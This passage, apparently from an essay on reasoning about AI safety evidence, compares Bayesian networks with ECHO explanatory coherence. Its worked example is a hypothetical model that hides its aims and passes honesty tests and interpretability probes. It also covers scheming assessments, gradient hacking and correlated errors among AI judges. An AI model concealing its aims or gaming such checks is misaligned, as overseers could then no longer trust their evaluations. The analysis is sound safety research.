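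In general, the probability of the claim after the reports is lowest when h = r / (1 + r). It falls as h rises towards this point and increases beyond it. For any two priors below 0.5, a critic can choose a small r that puts the low point below both, or a large r that puts it above both. She can therefore always find a case in which the supposedly more coherent pair of reports is less likely to be true. A further step extends the argument to all priors.

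Olsson assumes, like Bovens and Hartmann, that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses say. When comparing two cases, he holds the witnesses' reliability fixed but lets the prior of the claim vary. He concludes that a coherence measure can track truth here only by giving every pair of agreeing reports the same score, as the overlap measure does. Such a score cannot help in deciding how far to believe a particular pair.

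Both theorems allow agreement to support a claim. In every case calculated for them above, the reports raised the probability of the claims, if only from 0.3 to 0.37. But the theorems show that the content of the reports alone isn't enough to judge how much support their agreement gives. A reviewer who wants to know how strongly several clean results support H must also know how likely those results would be under R.

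### What coherence can still do

Some philosophers accept the theorems and look for a smaller role for coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, by almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one. Coherence might then serve as a rule of thumb, although a reviewer could not tell whether the evidence about a model that tries to pass its tests is one of the exceptions. Incoherence within a safety case, however, is often a good reason to revise it.

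Glass proposes choosing the best explanation by ranking rival hypotheses according to how well each coheres with the evidence. The ranking can depend on the coherence measure. Suppose that the prior for H is 0.8 and that the probe gives a clean reading in 90% of cases under H and in every case under R. Shogenji's ratio for the clean reading is then 0.98 with H and 1.09 with R, which ranks R higher, but the overlap is 0.72 with H and 0.22 with R, which ranks H higher.

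Shogenji's ratio and overlap give different results because only overlap takes into account how probable the hypotheses were beforehand. Shogenji's ratio, whose logarithm is Keynes's measure of confirmation, compares only how strongly the hypotheses predict the evidence. Both calculations need the same probabilities as Bayes' rule, so this version of inference to the best explanation still requires eliciting them.

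### Huemer's reply

Michael Huemer published a version of the argument against BonJour in 1997 but later decided that it did not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper of the same name, he rejects the assumption of conditional independence. That assumption was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, but he thinks a coherentist needs to assume only that, given that the first witness asserts the claim, the second is more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false.

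With that change, two reports that are worthless separately can be informative together. But a new problem appears. The illustrative figures below show it for a claim with a prior of 0.5. The first figure in each pair is the probability of the reports if the claim is true, and the second is their probability if it is false.

| Who asserts the claim | Original version | Claim's new probability | Revised version | Claim's new probability |
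|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Only the first | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.29 |

In the original version, the claim's probability stays at 0.5 after we hear that the first witness asserts it, and rises to 0.8 after we hear that both witnesses do. But the probability also rises to 0.8 if neither witness asserts the claim, which Huemer assumes no coherentist would want. He therefore reinterprets what it means for a single report to have no credibility. In the revised version, the probability stays at 0.5 if one witness asserts the claim and the other does not.

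This removes the odd result, but it gives up much of BonJour's position. A reviewer who has heard only the first witness doesn't know whether the second will agree. The claim's probability will rise to 0.8 if he does and return to 0.5 if he doesn't, so her present probability must lie between the two. With these figures it is 0.67, so a single report is already evidence for the claim in the ordinary sense.

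Huemer also questions two assumptions behind the impossibility theorems. The first is that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. Two witnesses who each assert a claim once provide the same content as one witness who asserts it twice, but only the two witnesses corroborate each other. The second concerns what "other things being equal" requires. Huemer would add the condition that each claim has the same prior as its counterpart in the other set. That excludes Bovens and Hartmann's comparison, because the average prior of a claim is 0.28 in set A and 0.42 in set B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that continuing to add such conditions may make coherence lead to truth by definition.

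The reply helps an assessor more with choosing tests than with interpreting a set of passes. In the running example, Huemer's replacement for independence requires that a model that has passed the honesty tests be more likely to give a clean probe reading if H is true than if R is true. The developer should therefore look for a second test that would still catch many of the concealing models that passed the first. If concealing models would pass both tests as easily as honest ones, the condition fails and the tests' agreement is still worthless. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, though he thinks probability theory alone does not refute it.

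### Poston's reply

Olsson doubts that switching to Thagard's theory would avoid the problem, since the content of a set of claims does not determine how likely the set is to be true. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, tests the idea by entering the witnesses into a simplified form of ECHO, which counts how many links are satisfied by a choice of which propositions to accept and reject. Poston rules out accepting two hypotheses that contradict each other.

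With one witness, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" each explain the report. Accepting either scores 2, so the report doesn't support one over the other. With two witnesses, Poston adds as data that they report the same event and that nobody has observed any contact between them. Truthful, independent witnesses would explain the agreement, but misleading witnesses would explain it only if they were colluding. The highest-scoring choice, at 12, accepts that the witnesses are truthful and independent. ECHO thus gives the result BonJour wanted, in which one report alone doesn't support the claim but two agreeing reports do.

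Poston rejects the assumption that each report remains worthless after the other arrives. He argues that a single witness of unknown reliability may deserve no trust, but that surprising agreement between two witnesses is a reason to think both reliable. He accepts that agreement does not always help. If two witnesses each flip a coin to decide what to say, their agreement is worthless on either approach, because they cannot be telling the truth for the right reasons.

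The result for two witnesses depends on a difference of one point. Under Poston's scoring rule, accepting that they are misleading and colluding gives a score of 11. The difference comes from the lack of observed contact, which independence explains and collusion does not. Without that data, the two stories would tie, so evidence against collusion decides between them. Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation* (2016), a symposium on an earlier book by Poston, quotes him as accepting that coherence cannot raise a belief's probability unless the data have "some initial probability".

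An assessor of the invented model cannot point to a lack of contact between the sources, because the same model produced both E1 and E2. R also doesn't need a separate hypothesis of collusion. Poston's misleading witnesses have to coordinate because they could tell many different false stories, but two misleading passes match automatically. R therefore explains the agreement as well as H does, so the two hypotheses tie, as they did in the earlier ECHO network before the reviewer added E3. E3 broke that tie with a finding about the model's training, which did not depend on how the model behaved under test.

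## What each method assumes when there are no frequencies

ECHO ranked H above R although nobody had estimated how often a concealing model would get past the probe. A critic may suspect that the program's default settings took the place of that estimate. To examine how the two methods are related, Thagard worked out, in the chapter that lists his seven principles, how a hypothetical program called PECHO could turn ECHO's input into a Bayesian network of the kind Pearl designed.

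### Turning explanations into probabilities

PECHO would start from the user's statements about what explains what, what contradicts what, and which propositions are data, rather than from the finished ECHO network. It could not simply replace ECHO's links with arrows, because the links work in both directions and the arrows in Pearl's networks run only from causes to effects.

Each proposition would become a variable that is either true or false, and propositions that contradict each other would become values of one variable, so that raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. This works for H and R, but not for every dispute. In ECHO's model of the debate between Copernicus and Ptolemy, Copernicus's claim that the sun is immobile at the centre of the universe contradicts two of Ptolemy's claims, that the earth is at the centre and that the sun circles it once a year.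 Ptolemy's two claims are compatible, so the three can't be alternative values of one variable.

When PECHO turns explanations into arrows, it needs many conditional probabilities that ECHO doesn't supply. If four hypotheses together explain a fact, the fact's probability table needs an entry for each of the 16 combinations of true and false hypotheses. The weight of an ECHO link might yield a rough probability for the fact if one hypothesis is true, but not if that hypothesis is false. Thagard calculated that PECHO would need 45,348 conditional probabilities for the Copernicus model, which has 143 propositions, and could take only 469 of them, about 1%, directly from ECHO's weights.

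The running example is small enough to convert by hand. H and R become the two values of one variable, with an arrow from that variable to each item of evidence. This is the network used earlier, which has seven probabilities. ECHO's input has equally weighted links corresponding to five of them, but nothing corresponding to the prior or to the probability of a clean training review under R.

If PECHO turned those equal weights into equal probabilities, the honesty tests and the probe would each have a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the training review would support H. With the earlier illustrative ratio of 2 for the review, a reviewer with a prior of 0.5 would reach a posterior of 0.67, and one with a prior of 0.8 would reach 0.89.

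### Loops and merged hypotheses

Pearl's basic method of calculation works only if no two nodes are connected by more than one path, whichever way the arrows point. One of his examples breaks this condition. Metastatic cancer can raise blood calcium and can also cause a brain tumour, and either can cause a coma, so two paths lead from the cancer to the coma. One remedy is to merge the calcium and the tumour into a single variable with four values, one for each combination.

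ECHO networks contain many loops, because two separate hypotheses that each explain the same two facts form one. Merging the hypotheses also lets PECHO imitate two of Thagard's principles. If the hypotheses explain a fact together, the fact must be more probable when both are true than when only one is. If they compete to explain it, Thagard would make the fact less probable when both are true.

The rule for competitors is stricter than it needs to be. In the earlier example of the faulty probe, an alarm was most likely, at 86%, when the probe was faulty and the model had a hidden aim, yet finding the fault still lowered the probability of a hidden aim. Thagard acknowledges that explaining away can do this in simple networks, but Pearl's method would still need a way to remove the loops in larger ones.

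Merging quickly becomes impractical. Some facts in the Copernicus model have one explanation that uses five Ptolemaic hypotheses and another that uses five Copernican ones. A variable that combined all ten would have 1,024 values. Those ten hypotheses also compete or cooperate with others, and chains of such relations connect all 80 of the model's explanatory hypotheses, so the merged variable would need 2⁸⁰ values, or about 10²⁴. Thagard also considered grouping only propositions that are all directly linked to one another, but the Copernicus model has more than 4,000 such groups, and he saw no clear way to assign their probabilities.

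The 2⁸⁰ values are a computing problem that results from one method of calculation, and Thagard allows that there may be more efficient ones. The 45,348 table entries are a different problem, because someone has to supply them however fast the computer is.

A formula such as noisy-OR would reduce the number of entries. Thagard rejects Pearl's version because it assumes that a fact is false whenever all its listed causes are false. Hobbs and colleagues used a version with a leak term, which removes this assumption, but the formula still can't represent hypotheses that explain a fact only in combination.

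### What the translation proves

The translation shows that a probabilistic network can, in principle, take account of the considerations that ECHO uses, if its tables satisfy certain inequalities. This makes it harder to dismiss explanatory coherence as incompatible with probability. It does not show that ECHO's scores are probabilities, or even good approximations to them. ECHO leaves 99% of the table entries open, and different ways of filling them in would produce different posteriors.

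Thagard compared ECHO with Pearl's results on the cancer example. Given Pearl's priors and conditional probabilities, ECHO strongly accepted only propositions that were highly probable by Pearl's calculation and strongly rejected only those that were improbable. It did so without merging any variables. This comparison and the burglary example with Holmes's statistics added both show that ECHO can use probabilities when they are available, but not that it does well without them. Thagard grants that ECHO may give a wrong answer where the full set of probabilities is known, and would use probability in those cases.

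The translation does not show that everyone who uses ECHO has implicitly assumed thousands of probabilities, but it does constrain the probabilities of any user who wants them to agree with ECHO. With only E1 and E2 in the network, ECHO scores H and R equally. A reviewer who accepts the network's likelihood ratios of 1.58 and 1.8 can agree that H and R are equally credible only if her prior for H was about 0.26. A reviewer whose prior was 0.5 can agree only if she thinks the two results together favour neither H nor R. A reviewer who started at 0.8 and considers both results favourable to H has to reject the tie.

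Legal scholars have had a similar argument about how courts should evaluate evidence. In *Coherence and probability in legal evidence*, Dahlman and Mackor investigated whether coherence can be reduced to probability. Mackor was more agnostic than Dahlman about the reduction, and held that their findings did not make the probabilistic approach superior. Her caution fits Thagard's result, because expressing a judgement in terms of probabilities doesn't supply their values. Thagard calls probabilism "the epistemology of Eternal Beings" and recommends that people rely on explanation instead.

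### What ECHO settles without asking

An assessor who accepts ECHO's defaults is still making choices that affect the result. One default starts H and R at the same level, so the reviewer's prior of 0.8 and her colleague's prior of 0.5 lead to the same network and the same scores.

ECHO also gives each single-hypothesis explanation a default weight of 0.04. In the Bayesian network, a clean probe reading had a probability of 0.9 under H and 0.5 under R, but in ECHO the default weights are the same for both explanations. The user can change this by giving each explanation a strength, which multiplies the default weight. Suppose the strengths are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 for H's explanations of the three items, and 0.6 and 0.5 for R's explanations of the first two. H then rises from 0.52 to 0.57, and R falls from 0.24 to −0.18. ECHO now rejects R, which it accepted under the default weights, so leaving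 out the strengths affected the result.

Another default is ECHO's penalty for extra assumptions. Probability theory also penalizes them, since two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, but the size of the penalty depends on the claims. Adding "the testers recorded the results correctly" to an explanation lowers its probability only slightly, while adding "the model obtained the test questions in advance" may lower it a great deal. ECHO halves the weights in both cases, because its penalty depends on the number of hypotheses, not their plausibility. An implausible addition can lose activation later through its other links, but only if the user has entered something that counts against it.

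### One rival or two

Because the penalty depends on a count, it also depends on how the assessor divides claims into propositions. Another reviewer could enter R as two hypotheses, "the model has a hidden aim" and "the model conceals its aim under test", which together explain E1 and E2. Her claim would mean the same thing, but ECHO would halve the weight of each link to the evidence.

The table shows the effect when a link of 0.02 joins the two halves of the rival and each inhibitory link has a weight of −0.06, as before.

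| How the reviewer enters the rival | Score of H | Score of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| As one proposition | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| As two, both inhibited by H | 0.68 | −0.35 for each |
| As two, with H inhibiting only "has a hidden aim" | 0.60 | −0.13 for the aim, 0.29 for the concealment |

In the second row, each half of the rival gets half as much support from the evidence but the full inhibition from H, so ECHO rejects both. Their negative scores then raise H's score. This version fits Thagard's competition principle better, since each half helps to explain facts that H also explains. The last row applies if the reviewer enters only the contradiction between having and not having a hidden aim. ECHO then accepts the claim that the model conceals its aim but rejects the claim that it has one.

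A Bayesian network has no such problem if its probabilities are consistent. The probability that the model has a hidden aim and conceals it is the same whether the reviewer represents this with one node or two. She might give different figures when asked in different ways, but the rules of probability imply that at least one of them is wrong. ECHO has no corresponding rule for deciding which wording is right. Thagard says that his principles apply to explanations that scientists have actually proposed. That helps when there is a published theory to follow, but a safety team usually writes both the claim and its rival.

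The choice of explanations matters even more than their wording. Critics of ECHO complain that the programmer supplies the explanations and that the theory never defines "explain". Byrne (1995), in *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*, answered the first complaint by taking explanations from two participants in an earlier experiment on jury decisions. Both had watched the same videotaped testimony about a fictional man who admitted killing another. One found the defendant not guilty on the ground of self-defence, and the other found him guilty of first-degree murder.

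ECHO scored each juror's own verdict higher than the alternative. With the first juror's story, it gave "not guilty" 0.40 and "first-degree murder" 0.03, and it accepted all of the defendant's testimony. With the second juror's story, it gave "not guilty" −0.54 and "first-degree murder" 0.57, and it rejected almost all of that testimony. Both stories also became more coherent overall when Byrne linked them to the testimony, although parts of the testimony contradicted each other.

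This is good evidence that ECHO can describe how people reason, though two jurors are a small sample. It is less reassuring about using ECHO to decide who is right, because the jurors' disagreement passed straight from the input to the output. Byrne accepts that ECHO's lack of a single definition of explanation may be a problem if it is used as a guide to how people ought to reason. Two Bayesian jurors could also disagree after hearing the same testimony, but they could compare their probability tables, find where they differed and work out how much each difference mattered.

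### What a network settles without asking

The network also involves hidden assumptions, because every entry in its tables must be filled. An assessor who has no idea whether a model with a hidden aim would get past the probe must still enter a number. If she enters 0.5 out of ignorance, the program treats it exactly like a 0.5 based on a thousand model organisms. She can rerun the calculation with other values, but each run still needs a specific number.

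The assessor must also decide which possibilities to include in the network. It has no node for the possibility that the developer tested one version of the model and released another, so no test result can make that possibility more probable. Defining R as "not-H" covers every kind of hidden aim, but it makes the entries harder to interpret. If half of all models with hidden aims were skilled concealers that got past the probe 90% of the time, and the other half were clumsy ones that got past it 10% of the time, the entry for R would be 0.5. To judge that entry, the assessor has to estimate how common each kind is, which the table doesn't show.

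The missing arrows in the graph also fix eight of the 15 probabilities that a full description would need, because they mean that the three items are treated as independent given H or R. Those eight numbers don't appear in the tables, but anyone who can read the graph can find the independence assumption and challenge it.

Both methods therefore replace unknown quantities with conventions. The network's conventions are easier to inspect because they have a definite meaning. An experiment on enough models could in principle show that an entry of 0.5 is wrong. Thagard chose 0.04 as the weight for an explanation because his program ran well with it, and no experiment could show that this weight is correct.

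### A release decision

Suppose the developer must decide whether to release the invented model. As an illustration, releasing it brings a benefit of 5 units if all goes well or badly, and a loss of 100 units if the model has a hidden aim. If p is the probability of H, the rule is:

release if (1 − p) × 100 < 5

The developer should release the model only if p is above 0.95. With the network's posterior of 0.958, the expected loss is 4.2, so the developer should release it. With the prior of 0.5, p is 0.851 and the expected loss is 14.9, so the developer should not release it. The decision changes at a prior of about 0.77, which no measurement of this model can confirm.

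The decision is just as sensitive to the table entries. If the reviewer keeps her prior of 0.8 but raises the probability of a clean probe reading under R from 0.5 to 0.6, p falls to exactly 0.95. The expected loss then equals the benefit, and the rule no longer permits release. Few experts could say confidently that the right figure is 0.5 rather than 0.6.

ECHO's score of 0.52 for H can't go into this rule, because 1 − 0.52 is not the chance that the model has a hidden aim. Thagard describes how to put activations on the same scale as probabilities by adding 1 to each, halving the result and rescaling the scores of contradictory propositions so that they add up to 1. With 0.52 for H and 0.24 for R, this gives 0.55 for H. Doubling the inhibition between H and R changes the result to 0.76. The reviewer's judgements about the model are the same in both cases, so the rescaled score cannot be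 her probability that H is true.

The score also doesn't reflect the stakes. If the loss were 10 units instead of 100, the developer would only need p to be above 0.5. H would still have a score of 0.52 in ECHO, but the user wouldn't know whether this was now enough.

Advocates of coherence can reply that a number based on guesses is worse than no number. The 0.958 appeared to justify a release, but changing one guess by 0.1 removed the justification. The loss of 100 and the benefit of 5 are also guesses. A committee that sees "95.8%" may stop asking whether the probe works. It would have a reason to look for better evidence if it read instead that concealment would explain two of the three results. Thagard thinks that in most real cases in science, law and medicine, too few probabilities are available to guide reasoning.

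This is a strong objection to using 0.958 as if someone had measured it, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. A developer who accepts the two stakes and releases it is acting as if p were above 0.95, even if no one wrote down a number. A purely qualitative rule, such as "release if ECHO accepts H and rejects R", would forbid release when R is one proposition but permit it when the reviewer splits R in two.

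The developer can also use the network without trusting any single figure. With the range of 0.58 to 0.96 for H found earlier, the expected loss is between about 4 and 42, so the evidence does not settle the question, and a cautious developer would wait. That conclusion relies on the ranges for the inputs, which are also judgements, but experts can give ranges more easily than a precise value for every entry. The developer can also calculate how far a better probe or a firmer prior would narrow the range for H, and use that to choose what to investigate next.

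The table sets out what an assessor accepts by using each method in its basic form:

| Question | Bayesian belief network | ECHO |
|---|---|---|
| What must the assessor supply? | A graph, priors and every table entry | Propositions, explanations, contradictions and a list of data |
| Where does prior belief in H enter? | As a stated probability | Nowhere, unless she enters base rates and the statistics behind them |
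| How strong is each item of evidence? | As strong as its probabilities under H and R make it | Equal weights for single-hypothesis explanations, unless she adds strengths |
| What does an extra assumption cost? | It depends on how probable the assumption is | A fixed share of the link weights |
| Which possibilities count? | Those that the nodes and their states cover, including a catch-all "not-H" | Only the hypotheses she has entered |
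| How do items of evidence depend on one another? | As the arrows and tables specify | The basic input has no measure of dependence |
| Does rewording a claim matter? | No, if the probabilities are consistent | Yes, and it can turn acceptance into rejection |
| What comes out? | A probability that she can weigh against a loss | A score from −1 to 1 that ranks rival hypotheses |

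## Correlated evidence and a model that hides its aims

The network's posterior of 0.958 for H is correct only if the three items of evidence are independent given H or R, and ECHO's basic input cannot record dependence. Both methods can therefore go wrong when several items can be wrong together, especially if the AI model is trying to produce clean results.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute describe the problem on a larger scale. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research leads to an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. This could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment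 could still be badly overconfident, even if every paper behind it states its uncertainty correctly.

Their example is a set of ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming unlikely. But all ten may assume the "persona selection model", a theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, the papers may all be wrong, and scheming is much more likely than the ten results suggest.

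Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents may share weights and training data, and those trained with the same reward model, which scores their answers, inherit its biases. Human reviewers tend to overlook the same mistakes. Researchers, human or AI, may share methods, concepts and assumptions.

Some of these connections are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's internal states. A reviewer who compared the papers two at a time would miss others. Suppose that, if H is false, each of three studies has a 50% chance of a favourable result, and the number of favourable results is always odd. Any two of the results are then independent, but all three are favourable with probability 0.25, twice the probability if all three were independent. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If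 an agent learned to manipulate its own training (known as gradient hacking), the arguments of every paper that had ruled this out of scope would fail at once.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help, and mention Bayesian belief networks as a way to map the correlations. They take the idea from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Bloomfield and Rushby proposed using such networks mainly for "what if" experiments with a range of values. They did not advocate assigning actual probabilities, and thought experts could rarely supply a full set of credible ones.

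### The ten studies as a network

A hypothetical example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Ten studies test H with the same method, which has a 0.5 probability of being valid whether or not H is true. If H is true, each study is favourable with probability 0.9. If H is false, each study is favourable with probability 0.1 when the method is valid and 0.9 when it is not.

A reviewer who looks at one study at a time will calculate that, if H is false, it is favourable with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If she treats all ten as independent, she multiplies:

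1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357

From a prior of 0.5, ten favourable studies would then bring H to 0.997. But the method is either valid in all ten studies or invalid in all ten. To represent this, she adds a node for the method's validity, with an arrow to each study, and averages over its two states only once:

0.9¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 2

The posterior is now only 0.67. The first study alone would have raised the probability of H to 0.64, so the other nine add almost nothing. Ten favourable results are very unlikely if H is false and the method is valid, but if the method is invalid, they are as likely as they would be if H were true.

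More studies of the same kind cannot solve the problem. If the method is valid with probability v, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − v), which is 2 when v is 0.5 and 10 when v is 0.9. The release rule in the earlier example required a probability above 0.95. A reviewer who starts at 0.5 can reach that only if she is about 95% sure that the method is valid, so she should spend her time checking the method.

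Reviewers who distrust AI-generated research might instead discount every study, but no fixed discount works for every number of studies. If they cut each likelihood ratio from 1.8 to 1.2, ten studies still give a combined ratio of 6.2, about three times the correct figure of 2. Cutting each ratio to about 1.07 would give the right answer for ten studies, but a hundred studies would then give a combined ratio of about 1,000, when the correct figure is still 2. Agents can produce papers quickly, so this error would grow with the research programme.

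Another option is to combine fewer papers. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent could periodically condense a body of research into a few new outputs. Developers would score these outputs by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. Human reviewers would have less to read and fewer correlations to consider. But if all the original papers assumed the persona selection model, an accurate condensation would probably assume it too.

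The ten favourable results also raise the probability that the method is invalid, from 0.5 to 0.67. This effect can be strong enough that good results lower confidence in the system. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed a network in which software passes its tests either because it is reliable or because the test oracle misses failures. With one set of values, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence in the software from 0.996 to 0.668. This happened because the tests raised the probability that the oracle was faulty from under 1% to 47%, and a faulty oracle made it more likely that the specification was also faulty and the software therefore unreliable.

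Littlewood and Wright found these values by a numerical search and do not claim that any expert would hold them. They regard such surprises as a strong warning against trusting a network's output without understanding what produces it. An analyst who entered one set of numbers into a program would have seen the 0.668 without learning why it was so low.

### The same ten studies in ECHO

In ECHO, the reviewer enters the ten results as data and H as the explanation of each. The hypothesis that the model has a hidden aim contradicts H, but it explains none of the results as long as everyone assumes the method is valid. With the settings used earlier, H scores 0.84, compared with 0.46 with only one study. ECHO counts each study as new support, just as the reviewer did when she multiplied the ten ratios.

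A critic then proposes that the method is invalid. Together with a hidden aim, this explains all ten results. The scores below use ECHO's halved weights for a joint explanation, and assume that H inhibits both hypotheses and that a link of 0.02 joins them:

| What the reviewer enters | H | "The model has a hidden aim" | "The method is invalid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only H explains the results | 0.84 | −0.50 | |
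| A hidden aim and an invalid method jointly explain them | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The same, with inhibition three times as strong | 0.89 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

H's score falls only slightly, but the idea of a hidden aim goes from rejected to accepted. This captures the critic's point that the ten results do not rule out a hidden aim. However, if the inhibition is tripled, ECHO rejects the critic's explanation, and H scores slightly higher than the 0.88 it would have at that setting without that explanation.

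Adding studies also has an odd effect in ECHO. At the original settings, ECHO rejects the critic's explanation after one study, with an activation of −0.39, but accepts it after ten, because each new result adds support to both sides while the contradiction between them stays equally strong. In the Bayesian network, the odds on H hardly change after the second study.

Both approaches fail in the same way if nobody notices that the pieces of evidence share a method. The network gives 0.997 and ECHO gives 0.84, and neither figure shows that anything is missing. Once someone has identified the shared method, the network requires the reviewer to estimate the probability that it is invalid, and changing that estimate from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the probability of H from 0.67 to 0.91. ECHO, by contrast, gives the same scores whether the method has a known flaw or a critic has only imagined one, unless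 the reviewer also enters evidence about the flaw.

ECHO also treats H and "the method is invalid" as competitors, because each helps to explain the results. Yet both can be true, since a poor method can be applied to an honest model. In the Bayesian network, each has a probability of 0.67 after the ten studies, and the probability that both are true is 0.33.

ECHO's advantage comes earlier, when the reviewer has to say what would explain the results if H were false. To enter a convincing rival explanation, she has to find something that would make all ten studies favourable, which leads her to their shared method. Someone filling in the network one study at a time could supply ten reasonable tables without looking for a common explanation.

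### Concealment as a shared cause

Evidence about a model that hides its aims has the same structure, with the model's skill at concealment in place of the invalid method. In the three-item network, a model with a hidden aim passed the honesty tests with probability 0.6 and had a clean probe reading with probability 0.5. Suppose, as before, that half of such models are skilled concealers, which pass both as often as an honest model does (0.95 and 0.9), and the other half are clumsy and pass with probabilities 0.25 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, so the tables for the individual items do not change.

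The combined result does change. If E1 and E2 were independent given R, both would be clean with probability 0.30. With the two kinds of model, that probability is 0.44, because a skilled concealer tends to get past both. Their combined likelihood ratio therefore falls from 2.85 to 1.94. With the training review included, the posterior for H falls from 0.958 to 0.940, and the developer should no longer release the model.

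Extra tests of the same kind would not restore the lost confidence. However many we add, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2, and the posterior cannot exceed 0.941. Three clean results rule out most clumsy concealers, so skilled ones, which these tests can't detect, already account for about 97% of the remaining probability of a hidden aim.

In a Bayesian calculation, evidence that H and R predict equally well does not change their relative probabilities, but in ECHO it can shrink the gap between their scores. H led R by 0.52 to 0.24 in the original example because H alone explained the training review. If the developer adds eight more tests that both hypotheses explain, the scores become 0.83 and 0.82. The training review is as informative as before, but both scores are now so high that its effect hardly shows. An ECHO user can avoid this by leaving out results that both hypotheses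 explain, but she must decide which results those are, whereas in a Bayesian network the probabilities determine this.

The training review is valuable here because a model that is good at passing tests has no obvious way to make its training record look harmless. The review's reliability depends on other factors, such as whether the logs are complete and whether the reviewers know what to look for. An agent that could manipulate its own training might make the review and the tests less independent, which is one reason Bowkis and colleagues use gradient hacking as their example of a correlation that appears suddenly.

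### Finding dependence that nobody has named

Diverse methods are the most direct protection. If the ten studies use several methods, each valid with probability 0.5 independently of the others, ten favourable results are worth much more:

| Number of methods | Studies per method | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of H, from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
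| 5 | 2 | 30 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1 | 357 | 0.997 |

Using different methods can also expose a problem when their results conflict, as those of an invalid honesty test and a valid probe might. Barrett and colleagues suggested that several diverse arguments for the same claim might stop confidence from falling towards zero in a realistic safety case. How much these arguments help depends on whether their weaknesses are independent.

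Pieces of evidence are often not independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car whose radar and lidar both miss a stationary object, because the algorithms for both sensors have trouble telling static objects from the background. Using different physical principles reduces such common causes but does not remove them. Similarly, errors in a specification can mislead both statistical testing and formal verification. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, either method alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the software. Together they leave 0.045, about three times the 0.014 obtained by multiplying the two doubts.

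Philosophers have also questioned whether varied evidence is always stronger. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) compared two favourable reports from one instrument with one from each of two independent instruments. In their model, an unreliable instrument gives favourable reports at random. If it does so only 20% of the time, and each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, two reports from one instrument raise the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.80, while reports from two instruments raise it only to 0.77. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two favourable reports in a row, so they are evidence that the instrument works.

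This exception does little to help the developer. By Bovens and Hartmann's formula for repeated measurements of the same thing, two favourable reports from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than one from each of two instruments only if an unreliable instrument gives favourable reports less than half the time. An honesty test that a concealing model can detect almost always gives favourable results. When such a test is used to check different predictions of a hypothesis, a second favourable result can even lower confidence in the hypothesis, because it suggests that the test gives favourable results whether or not the predictions are true.

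Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often systematically biased, not random. If they are modelled that way, varied evidence does better than repetition, at least when fully independent sources are compared with fully dependent ones. Real cases usually fall between the two. In Claveau's example, the OPERA and ICARUS experiments used different detectors but the same beam to test whether neutrinos travel faster than light. Similarly, a safety probe and an honesty test work differently but examine the same model.

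Independent teams can catch errors that come from one group's habits or incentives, but they can still share a specification, a textbook or a blind spot. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes classic studies in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, because the programs shared a specification or the inputs were difficult. It adds that AI models from different developers can also fail together if they rely on the same faulty data.

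AI reviewers seem to be less independent than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges, built from five small open models with two kinds of prompt, to choose the better of two answers. The average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges was 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information, measured by the variance of their average error:

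effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Three of the strongest current models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. In this experiment, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

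Earlier work also found correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and warns that developers may come to rely on AI oversight just as this happens. In all these experiments, researchers could count the shared errors because they knew the right answers. Nobody can do this for judgements about hidden aims, so errors in those judgements could be more or less correlated.

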